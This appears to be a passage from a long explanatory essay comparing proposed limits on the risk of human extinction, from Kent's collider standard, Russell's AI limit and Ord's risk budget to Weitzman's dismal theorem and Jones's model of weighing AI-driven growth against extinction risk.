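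One of the panel's own results supports Kent. Some physicists have speculated that a violent enough collision could tip empty space into a different state, destroying everything as the change spread at the speed of light. About 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions have already occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would add only 2 × 10¹¹, which gives a bound on the risk of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ over its lifetime. This is far below even the limit of 10⁻²², although the bound is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had called even a 1 in a million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the subject is a global catastrophe.

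The limit is much harder to apply to activities with no specific danger to study. Nobody could show that publishing a chemistry paper has less than a 10⁻²² chance of eventually contributing to human extinction. Kent's standard makes sense only where someone has described how the activity could cause a catastrophe.

People also value things other than survival, and many take risks for pleasure. Kent granted this, but thought that human lives were the most widely shared value and that there was no agreement on any other basis for policy.

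The most popular alternative was to compare a new risk of extinction with the natural risk. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, on a 1994 estimate that Kent cites, and might well wipe out humanity. Allowing for some chance that people would survive, the natural risk is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ a year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than about 10⁻⁹ a year, or far smaller in a stricter version. Staff at Brookhaven and CERN discussed this test as a possible justification for RHIC. CERN's main bound, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, would narrowly fail it.

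Kent saw no reason why one risk should excuse another that people could easily avoid. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that natural causes kill far more, or that nearly everyone now alive will die within 120 years anyway. The asteroid risk is also partly avoidable. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. If people learned to deflect large ones, the asteroid test would become stricter, even though nothing about colliders had changed.

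The test still has some appeal, because a risk well below the natural risk hardly changes humanity's overall prospects. This is true only if there are few such risks, since a thousand activities at the limit would together pose a risk of 1 in a million a year.

### Proposed limits for human extinction

*Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) derives limits on extinction risk from three obligations to people not yet born: to treat them fairly, to let humanity complete its unfinished business, and to keep their options open. The limits are all 10⁻²⁰ or lower.

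Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, proposes a much looser limit for AI, about 1 in 100 million a year. In his December 2025 testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards (quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*). This is a version of the asteroid test, so Kent's objections apply to it.

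Russell has also compared the limit of 1 in 100 million with a 1 in a million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown, in a Munich talk that Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*. He argued that people accept the meltdown risk because the benefit of nuclear power is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. An interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), gives different figures, with meltdown at 1 in 10 million and extinction between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

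Neither version requires extinction to be more than a hundred times rarer than a meltdown, although extinction would kill eight million times as many people as a reactor accident that eventually killed 1,000. If a meltdown is allowed once in a million years, a limit set in proportion to deaths would be about 10⁻¹³ a year for extinction. Russell's figure is some 80,000 times looser, so the nuclear comparison supports a much stricter limit than the one Russell draws from it.

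The table compares the main proposals. Expected deaths are for today's 8 billion people, except in Compton's case.

| Proposal | Limit | Expected deaths at the limit | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton | 3 in a million for one test | 7,000 | Personal judgement in wartime |
| Russell | 10⁻⁸ a year | 80 a year | Natural background risk, and nuclear meltdowns |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ a year | 8 a year | Natural risk of extinction |
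| Kent, present lives only | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 8 in a million a year | Rules on radioactive waste |
| Tonn | 10⁻²⁰ or lower | Less than 1 in 10 billion | Obligations to future generations |
| Kent, with future lives | 10⁻²² a year | 8 in 10 trillion a year | The same rules and 10¹⁷ future lives |

For RHIC, the choice between these limits matters a lot. CERN's main bound is below Russell's limit, slightly above the asteroid limit and two million times Kent's. For AI, the choice hardly matters if researchers' own estimates are anywhere near right. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, a million times Russell's limit and thousands of times what Compton would accept in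 wartime. The public has also reacted very differently to AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss odds of 10% or 20%.

These comparisons need care because the figures can cover different periods and outcomes. Russell said in Munich that AI was off by a factor of 10 million, but this compares a yearly limit with a 1 in 10 estimate that has no stated period. Some of the other estimates are for catastrophic harm to humanity, which is broader than extinction. The estimates are also personal judgements, and Russell testified that he did not know where the widely quoted figures come from. Compton's example shows that a confident number from a leading scientist may mean little.

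Russell's proposal doesn't depend on those estimates being right, because it would require the developer to show before deployment that the risk is below the limit. To do that, the developer would need an upper bound on the risk. The physicists at Brookhaven and CERN could calculate one because they had a well-tested theory and evidence from billions of years of natural collisions. AI developers have neither, so at present they could not show that the risk is below 1 in 100 million, even if it is.

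Kent and Russell both want the limit set before anyone needs to apply it. When Brookhaven's collider was almost ready to run, the laboratory's director chose the physicists who reviewed it, and they had no agreed standard for judging their results. Kent proposed that society agree on acceptable bounds in advance, and that experts with no stake in an experiment join the debate well before the experiment is due to start. Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

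## A risk budget for the whole human future

Limits on single reactors or experiments don't cap the total risk to humanity, so in the 2020 book *The Precipice* Toby Ord proposes that humanity set a strict risk budget for its entire future and divide it carefully among the generations.

The purpose of the budget is existential security, Ord's term for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Ord considers zero risk impossible and thinks aiming for it might do harm. Existential security requires people to get through the dangers of the next few decades and build safeguards that keep later risks small.

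### How the risks of many centuries add up

Humanity survives T centuries only if it survives each of them, so the chance of survival is a product:

S(T) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_T),

where r₁ is the risk of an existential catastrophe in the first century, r₂ is the risk in the second if humanity gets that far, and so on. The table gives the result for five possible futures. The last column covers a billion years.

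| Risk per century | Survival after 10 centuries | After 1,000 centuries | After 10 million centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 in 6 | 16% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Constant 1% | 90% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| Constant 0.1% | 99% | 37% | Almost zero |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% divided by the century's number | 97% | 93% | 85% |

At a constant risk of 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. Ord calls this an excellent start, but our species has already lasted about 2,000 centuries. Any constant risk, however small, makes a catastrophe almost certain eventually.

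A falling risk can avoid this if it falls fast enough. For small risks, 1 − r is close to e^(−r), so

S(T) ≈ e^−(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

Humanity has some chance of surviving for ever only if the sum of every century's risk is finite. When the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, the sum is 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 90%. When the risk is 1% divided by the century's number (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on), it also falls steadily, but the sum grows without limit and the chance of survival goes to zero.

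The chance of survival falls toward zero extremely slowly on this path. It would take about 7 × 10²⁹ centuries to drop below a half, and the universe is only about 140 million centuries old. For the first million years, this path is the safer of the two. The sum of the risks therefore has to be finite only if the future is endless. If the future has an end, the sum only has to be small by then, and even a constant risk can be low enough. For example, a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

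Ord thinks a continual fall in risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds. Institutions and knowledge that reduce risk in one century can go on reducing it in later ones, so the effort need not keep growing. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover.

### Dividing the budget

If humanity accepts a 10% chance of ever suffering an existential catastrophe, the risks of all centuries can add up to at most −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, on a logarithmic scale. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk for this century comes to −ln(5/6), or about 0.18, on the same scale. If the estimate is right, this century alone will exceed the budget for humanity's whole future.

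Dividing the risk budget equally among generations seems fair, but each share would be tiny, or zero if the future has no end. Over ten million centuries, each century would get a risk of about 1 in 100 million, or 1 in 10 billion a year. That is a hundred times stricter than the limit Stuart Russell proposes for AI.

Ord's falling schedule gives about 65% of the total risk budget to the first ten centuries. This makes practical sense, because the earliest generations start with the highest risks and have had the least time to learn how to reduce them. The schedule also lets them endanger everyone who comes later without facing any danger from later generations in return.

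A government could ask for a share of the risk budget in proportion to its population, its economy or its past restraint, as governments do with carbon emissions. But it is often unclear which country is responsible for a risk. If two nuclear powers threaten each other, each could argue that the danger comes from the other. A laboratory in one country may build a pathogen with methods that scientists elsewhere published. Unused shares would also be a problem, since a country without dangerous laboratories should not open one just because it has some of its share left.

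Ord has estimated the risk from each main source over the next hundred years. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) discusses his figures for AI and engineered pandemics, and *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (AlterNet, 2020) gives those for nuclear war and climate change. The last column of the table shows how much risk each source would be allowed if all were cut by the same proportion to bring the total down to 1%.

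| Source | Ord's estimate | Proportional share of a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.6% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| All natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0006% |
| Everything else | About 3% | About 0.2% |
| Total | 16.7% | 1% |

Proportional cuts are simple, but they don't account for cost. It might be far cheaper to leave nuclear and climate risk unchanged and cut the others by a factor of 21 instead of 17. Proportional shares would also reward whichever technology starts out most dangerous.

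Natural risks use up some of the budget without anyone choosing to take them. At 1 in 10,000 a century, they hardly matter at first. But under Ord's schedule, the whole allowance for a century drops below that level after about 44 centuries, so people would eventually have to reduce natural risks too. Doing so can create new dangers, because technology that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also deflect one towards it. Ord has argued against developing the technology for this reason.

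The shares also depend on one another, because removing one danger achieves less if another soon ends humanity anyway. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) shows this with an earlier estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by a hundredth. If humanity would otherwise last a million years and the biological risk is fairly high, the programme costs between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life it saves. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme reduces the risk only in the present century, the cost is $250 to $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

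### Why risk is harder to budget than carbon

A carbon budget caps the total carbon dioxide that people can emit while keeping warming below a chosen level. Governments can estimate their countries' emissions from the fuel burned, and scientists can measure the concentration in the air. Forests and machines can remove some of the gas.

Nobody can measure a century's existential risk directly. Ord warned readers not to treat his estimates as precise or completely objective, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* records, and meant them to show only the right order of magnitude. An error of a factor of three could put this century's risk anywhere between about 6% and 50%. Both figures would far exceed a budget of 1%, so the uncertainty wouldn't matter much today. It would matter a great deal in a safer century, when people had to tell a risk of 0.5% from one of 1.5%.

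New information also changes the risk estimates. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that climate risk had fallen, partly because countries had made progress in controlling emissions and partly because scientists now think extreme warming is less likely. Only the progress on emissions made the world safer, since the new science showed that the danger had been smaller all along. Ord also judged that the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

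The biggest difference is that emitted carbon stays behind, while a risk that people survive may leave nothing. If this century carries a 1% risk and no catastrophe happens, the next generation is no worse off than if the risk had been zero. It could reasonably decide that the past doesn't matter and start Ord's schedule again at 1%. If every generation reasons this way, the risk stays at 1% and humanity lasts another 100 centuries on average, although each generation believes it is keeping to a budget of 10%.

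### How much it is worth to cut this century's risk

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a series of models to argue that greater danger to humanity often doesn't justify spending more on reducing that danger, although it seems obvious that it would.

The simplest model assumes that every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r, and that a catastrophe ends all value. The expected value of the future is then

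v(1 − r) / r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999. Suppose people can cut the risk in their own century by a fraction f but cannot change later risks. Doing so is worth f centuries of human life, however high the risk per century is. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth half a century, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. The larger cut is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it protects is proportionally shorter.

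More generous assumptions help less than one might expect. Suppose each century is worth more than the last, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half a century of today's life when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%. If all centuries are instead equally valuable, cutting the risk in every century by 90% is worth only 45 centuries to a society that starts at 20%, because a constant 2% risk would remain and the sum would still be finite.

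The result is very different if we live in what Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", when the risk is high but will soon fall to a very low level. The table shows Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
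| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on getting through it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

If anything, these models show why a risk budget would be valuable, because reducing risk today is worth far more if later generations keep their own risks low. But the case for urgent action then depends on predicting that they will, and Thorstad finds the usual reasons for that prediction weak. Ord and Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how this would make the risk many times smaller. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile AI or a pathogen that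 travellers could carry. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period.

Ord replied in the online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that very low risks are possible. His example was the nautilus, a sea creature whose lineage has survived for about 500 million years, which suggests an extinction risk of around 1 in a billion a year. Even a 1 in 400 chance that humanity lasts as long would add more than a million years to its expected future. The arithmetic is correct, but the nautilus's survival is better evidence about natural risks than about human-caused ones, such as weapons. Ord also acknowledged that much of the value in such an estimate comes from a small chance of an enormous future, and that some people may not want to base decisions on that.

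The two agree more than their exchange suggests. Ord had already written in *The Precipice* that reducing the risk in one century is less valuable if the risk is high in later centuries, and both think the risk must fall and stay low.

### Whether one generation can bind the next

Ord would keep the risk down through a constitution for humanity that commits each generation to a diminishing share of the budget. Thorstad doubts that such commitments would hold. Reaching very low risks may require large sacrifices, people are often impatient, and each generation bears only a tiny part of the loss from extinction. Earlier generations also can't punish a later one for breaking the rules.

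Self-interest would help at first, because people facing a 1 in 6 risk have good reason to reduce it. At 1 in a million a century, however, the danger to each living person is negligible, and almost all the benefit of further cuts goes to people not yet born. Support for the budget would therefore be weakest in the later centuries, when the schedule is strictest.

A few careless generations could use up the risk budget of many later ones. In Thorstad's example, the target is a risk of 1 in a million per century, and one generation runs a risk of 1 in 10. A hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

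Some governments have appointed commissioners for future generations or asked citizens' assemblies to represent them. These measures can make a political system somewhat more patient, but Thorstad expects voters to reject a government that is much more patient than they are. A constitution that nobody could amend or escape would solve this problem, but it would need an authority strong enough to enforce it worldwide and forever, and that authority could become a permanent tyranny. It is also unclear what right people have to bind descendants who had no say in the constitution.

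The present generation has more influence over what it leaves behind. It can dismantle weapons, build better defences against disease and pass on what it has learned about dangerous technologies. These steps make it easier for later generations to keep the risk low, whether or not they feel bound by a budget.

### Moving faster through a dangerous period

People who worry about total risk often want to slow technology down. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this can increase the risk instead. In their basic model, the yearly risk δ depends on the level of technology A. The total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

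total risk = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA.

If technology advances twice as fast through a dangerous stage, people spend half as long in it and face half the risk. If progress stops, the yearly risk never goes away and a catastrophe becomes certain. Returning to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the last century again.

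Faster progress lowers the total risk only if there is a safe stage to reach. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest why it might fall. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they give up more income for safety. The risk first rises with technology and then falls, in an inverted U that economists call a Kuznets curve. This result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In a borderline case, the yearly risk falls in proportion to 1/time, like the last row of the survival table, and humanity eventually dies out.

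In an illustrative calculation where the economy grows by 2% a year and today's risk is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving for ever, leaving aside natural disasters. A sudden jump ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, and one bad decision about a dangerous technology could easily cancel the gain.

Faster progress can also increase the total risk when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new invention carries a fixed risk, whatever the pace, moving faster brings the risk forward without changing the total. But if inventing many things at once is more dangerous than inventing them one by one, for example because regulators can't keep up, moving faster can increase the total. In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that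 the safest rate of progress is typically above zero and may easily be high.

The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) treats this as a case against pausing technology, since a pause "merely increases exposure time". That conclusion is broader than the model supports. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study speeding up or slowing down all technologies together, and they write that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for making pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than changing the overall speed. They also give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable that technology cannot speed up, and fast enough growth reduces the chance of long-run survival from above zero to zero. A pause on one dangerous technology could be useful if safety research continued in the meantime.

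Most of the criticism concerns the Kuznets curve. Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner, made consumption the source of danger, while most of the risk people worry about comes from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the current model, in which technology raises the risk directly, meets this objection. The model still assumes that governments choose the best policy, and they acknowledge that policy failures could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could stop people from spending enough on safety. A participant in an early online discussion of the work, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. This is a serious problem for the theory, because the wealthiest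 countries today also have some of the largest nuclear arsenals.

If the growth models are even partly right, a cap on the total risk has an advantage over a cap on each year's risk. Suppose a society can spend 200 years at a risk of 0.1% a year before reaching safety, or 100 years at 0.15%. The total risk is about 18% on the slow path and 14% on the fast one. A yearly limit of 0.1% would forbid the safer choice, while a budget would allow it. But the fast path is safer only if the safe period arrives after 100 years. Anyone who wanted to take a large risk now could claim that it would bring safety sooner, and nobody could check the claim until long after the risk was taken.

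## Fixed limits or weighing costs and benefits

In the growth models, a yearly cap on risk can forbid the safer of two paths. That is one reason to weigh each risk against its benefits instead of setting a fixed limit. Regulators of ordinary industry do both. They set an upper limit that applies whatever the benefit, and they weigh costs and benefits for risks below it. For global catastrophes, the two approaches can allow very different levels of risk. Kent's limit is about one in a million billion a year, while *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) describes conditions under which a society should accept a one in three chance of extinction in exchange for faster growth.

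### Reasons to rule some risks out

The case for fixed limits has four premises: the loss would be irreversible, its probability is too uncertain to use in calculating an expected cost, people weigh costs and benefits badly when they have something to gain, and it is wrong to impose such a danger on others without their consent.

Irreversibility matters because ordinary weighing of costs and benefits lets later gains make up for earlier losses. Suppose a society can repeatedly take a gamble that makes it 50% richer with 99% probability and destroys it with 1% probability. Each round raises expected wealth by almost half, so a society that maximised expected wealth would gamble every time. It would have a 37% chance of still existing after 100 rounds, and less than 1% after 500. A defender of weighing can rightly reply that a sensible calculation would count destruction as far worse than the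 loss of wealth, but someone then has to put a value on survival.

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out what happens when the probabilities are uncertain too. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), he fitted two curves to the same evidence about climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both curves give a 50% chance of at least 3°C. One is the upper half of a bell curve, which has a "thin tail" that falls very quickly, while the other has a "fat tail" that falls more slowly.

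| Eventual warming of at least | Chance with a fat tail | Chance with a thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion |

For 10°C of warming, the two curves give probabilities that differ by a factor of 20,000. Nobody can tell from experience which curve is right, because people have only observed modest warming. Being unsure which curve is right also makes the tail fatter. A scientist who gives the thin-tailed curve a 90% chance of being right and the fat-tailed one a 10% chance should put the probability of 10°C at about 0.14%, 2,000 times the thin-tailed figure.

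The fat-tailed curve is close to

P(warming ≥ s) ≈ 0.5 × (3 / s)³,

so doubling the warming makes it about an eighth as likely. If doubling the warming also makes the harm at least eight times as great, the extreme cases keep adding to the expected harm and the total has no limit. With the bell curve, the total would stay finite.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a general version of this result, which he called the dismal theorem. When nobody can rule out unlimited harm, the expected loss can grow without bound, and an analyst weighing costs against benefits would recommend giving up almost anything to avoid the harm. Analysts can get a finite answer by capping the loss, which in effect puts a monetary value on the survival of civilisation. The answer then depends on that value, which nobody can determine from data.

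Analysts can also make a catastrophe look minor without noticing. Weitzman applied a standard formula for climate damage to 10°C of warming, at which much of the world might become dangerously hot for people. The formula gives a loss of 19% of output. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. William Nordhaus, whose climate model uses the formula, had never intended it for such high temperatures.

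Nordhaus (2010) replied that the dismal theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. Scientists also now consider extreme warming less likely than they did then. Weitzman had conceded that the tail probabilities were "wildly uncertain" and that the theorem doesn't settle how much caution is enough. The theorem is a strong argument against trusting a calculation that leaves out the worst cases, but it gives weaker support for any particular limit, since where to set the limit is as uncertain as the tail probabilities.

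Similar concerns led the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) to argue, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, for a rule of taking precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. One reason is the difference between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. The others are that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, and that politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. The last two are mistakes in weighing costs and benefits, so much of the principle could appeal to someone who wants to weigh them better.

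A flexible cost-benefit calculation leaves room for forms of motivated reasoning other than delay. A death two centuries from now counts for about 50 times as much at a discount rate of 1% a year as at 3%. Weitzman remarks that, over such long periods, an analyst can defend almost any answer by choosing a suitable discount rate. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that expressing personal intuitions as numbers can make them look objective. A limit is harder to manipulate if it is agreed before anyone knows which project it will stop. But it can still reflect the interests of whoever drew it up, and industries can lobby to loosen it later.

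The remaining premise is that it matters who bears the danger. A rock climber may accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for pleasure, but a company that exposed its neighbours to the same risk for profit would wrong them, even if the profit outweighed the expected deaths in a cost-benefit calculation. When it isn't possible to ask people for consent, the usual remedy is to compensate them, which would be impossible after human extinction.

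Taken strictly, this argument would forbid almost everything, including driving, which puts strangers at some risk without their consent. People usually defend driving on the grounds that nearly everyone benefits from a system that lets others drive too. Lack of consent therefore counts most heavily against projects that endanger the whole world and benefit only a few people, and less against a vaccine programme that would protect most of the people it puts at risk.

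### The safe minimum standard

Environmental economists have a rule, the safe minimum standard, that combines a fixed limit with an exception for cost. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed it in 1952 for resources that people can deplete beyond recovery, such as soils and wild species. Under the standard, people must keep enough of the resource for it to renew itself. Richard Bishop applied the standard to endangered species in 1978, arguing that society should follow it unless the cost is unacceptably large.

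The safe minimum standard shifts the burden of proof. In an ordinary cost-benefit test, someone who wants to save a rare plant must show that it is worth more than the dam that would flood its valley. The plant's value may be unknown, so the test tends to favor the dam. Under the safe minimum standard, the dam's builders must show that going without the dam would be intolerable. They can estimate the price of electricity from another source, which is much easier than estimating the value of a species.

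This standard works well when precaution is cheap. When precaution is expensive, the decision depends on which costs are "unacceptably large", and the standard doesn't define that phrase. Biologists can try to estimate the minimum population a species needs to survive, but the chance of catastrophe from a laboratory or an AI system may rise steadily, with no natural point at which to set a limit.

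### Reasons to weigh each risk

A limit on a technology's risk can make people less safe if it doesn't account for the risks the technology would reduce. Suppose that a new method of making vaccines carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic accident over a century, but would cut the risk from natural and engineered pandemics by 0.5 percentage points. A limit of 0.01% on any single technology would forbid the method, and the total risk would be 0.4 percentage points higher than if the method were allowed.

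Sunstein (2003) made this objection to the precautionary principle in general. Regulation, inaction and everything in between can create dangers, so a principle that forbids creating them "leads in no direction at all". The principle seems to give advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Weitzman raised the same difficulty for the dismal theorem. He asked, without claiming to know the answer, whether taking the theorem too literally would stop all progress, and how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

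Sunstein's 2006 principle is narrower because it applies only to catastrophes, but choosing the option with the least bad worst case can still go wrong. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* lists three ways: the precaution may itself impose high costs and risks, it may eliminate large benefits or "miracles", and it may create new risks that are just as uncertain. Miracles are a serious consideration when the principle is applied to artificial intelligence. A ban that prevented a disaster might also prevent a cure for cancer, and nobody can put a firm probability on either.

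Cut-offs are arbitrary too. If the limit is 1% a century, a project with an estimated risk of 0.9% may go ahead and one at 1.1% may not, although the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Weitzman made the same complaint about his fellow economists, many of whom set very small probabilities to zero and discarded the worst cases. A cost-benefit calculation may therefore include a cut-off that nobody discussed, even if it appears to have none.

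A limit on its own also gives people no reason to reduce a risk that is already below it. If a laboratory's risk is 0.9% and a cheap filter would cut it to 0.2%, a 1% limit doesn't require the filter. The British duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable solves this problem, but it involves weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk it removes. So even people who want a firm upper limit usually have to compare costs and benefits too.

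### How much extinction risk growth could buy

Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses a model to weigh the very rapid growth AI might bring against the risk that it causes human extinction. In the simplest version, people choose how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use makes everyone 10% richer but has a 1% chance of ending the world. Jones made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off.

People should keep going as long as another year's growth is worth more than another year's risk. They should stop when

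v(c) = g / δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year on average, and Jones takes the value of a year of life to be about $250,000, so v is roughly 6 today. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 10. People should therefore run the AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years' consumption.

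How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, which economists express with a number, γ. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose income has doubled. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and if γ is 3, an eighth.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
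| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, people go on wanting more income for a long time, and they accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When γ is 2, v(c) equals 7c − 1, where today's consumption is 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher, and from then on people have too much to lose. The results are just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v(c) of 6, so people should not run the AI at all, even if γ is 1.

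A second version of the model has a single risk at the start, followed by faster growth for as long as humanity survives. The table gives the highest risk that people should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, unlimited wealth adds surprisingly little because there is a ceiling on how good a year of life can be. With γ at 2, a year at today's consumption scores 6 on the model's scale, and a year of infinite consumption scores 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver part of that improvement without any gamble. In slides from a November 2025 talk, Jones (2025) says that people need more years to enjoy the life they have, not a fourth flat-screen television.

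Longer lives change the answer because a lower death rate from other causes can offset the risk of dying in an extinction. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and a person who cares only about staying alive has no reason to prefer death from cancer to death from AI. The acceptable risk then rises to more than a quarter, even if γ is 3.

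That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a 10% chance of extinction is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people see a difference and that the limits might be stricter if the model reflected it. The model also leaves out the possibility of waiting. If ten years of safety research would halve the risk, it could be better to delay the AI than to accept or refuse it now.

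The model's strictest figure for faster growth, 1.9%, is far looser than the limits others have proposed. Spread over a century, it is about 1 in 5,000 a year, roughly 19,000 times Stuart Russell's limit for AI. Most of the gap comes from weighing the benefits, which Russell's limit doesn't account for.

But weighing costs and benefits doesn't always favour taking the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the same value of life to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head. In most of the cases the model covers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI is justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

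A single cut-off also hides the fact that people would accept different levels of risk. In the first version of the model, with γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, an American with average consumption should refuse to run the AI at all. For someone who consumes half as much, v is only 2.5, and it is worth running the AI for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10%. Neither person is making a mistake, but both their lives depend on the same decision.

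### When every option exceeds the limit

Some of the hardest decisions arise when doing nothing is also dangerous. Stratospheric aerosol injection, for example, would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Cremer and Kemp write that it doesn't seem to pose a direct risk of global catastrophe. But if a nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had been preventing would arrive quickly, an effect called termination shock.

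Suppose that a society has set a limit of 1% a century on the risk of climate catastrophe, but has already let the climate warm so far that the risk is 5%. With spraying, the risk falls to 1% as long as nothing interrupts it. There is a 10% chance of a long interruption, which would lead to catastrophe one time in five. The total is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

The table adds two other options. All the figures are invented.

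| Option | Risk of catastrophe over the century |
|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 5% |
| Cut emissions as fast as possible | 3% |
| Spray and leave emissions unchanged | 2.9% |
| Cut emissions and spray a smaller amount | 1.5% |

A limit of 1% rejects all four options and can't rank them. If people read it as a rule about new actions, it permits only the options without spraying, including carrying on as before, which is the worst choice in the table. Weighing costs and benefits favours the last option, even without precise probabilities. If that option carries a risk of 0.8% without an interruption and 8% with one, it remains the best choice until the chance of an interruption reaches about 31%. Spraying alone is much more sensitive to interruptions, and becomes worse than carrying on as before once that chance exceeds 21%.

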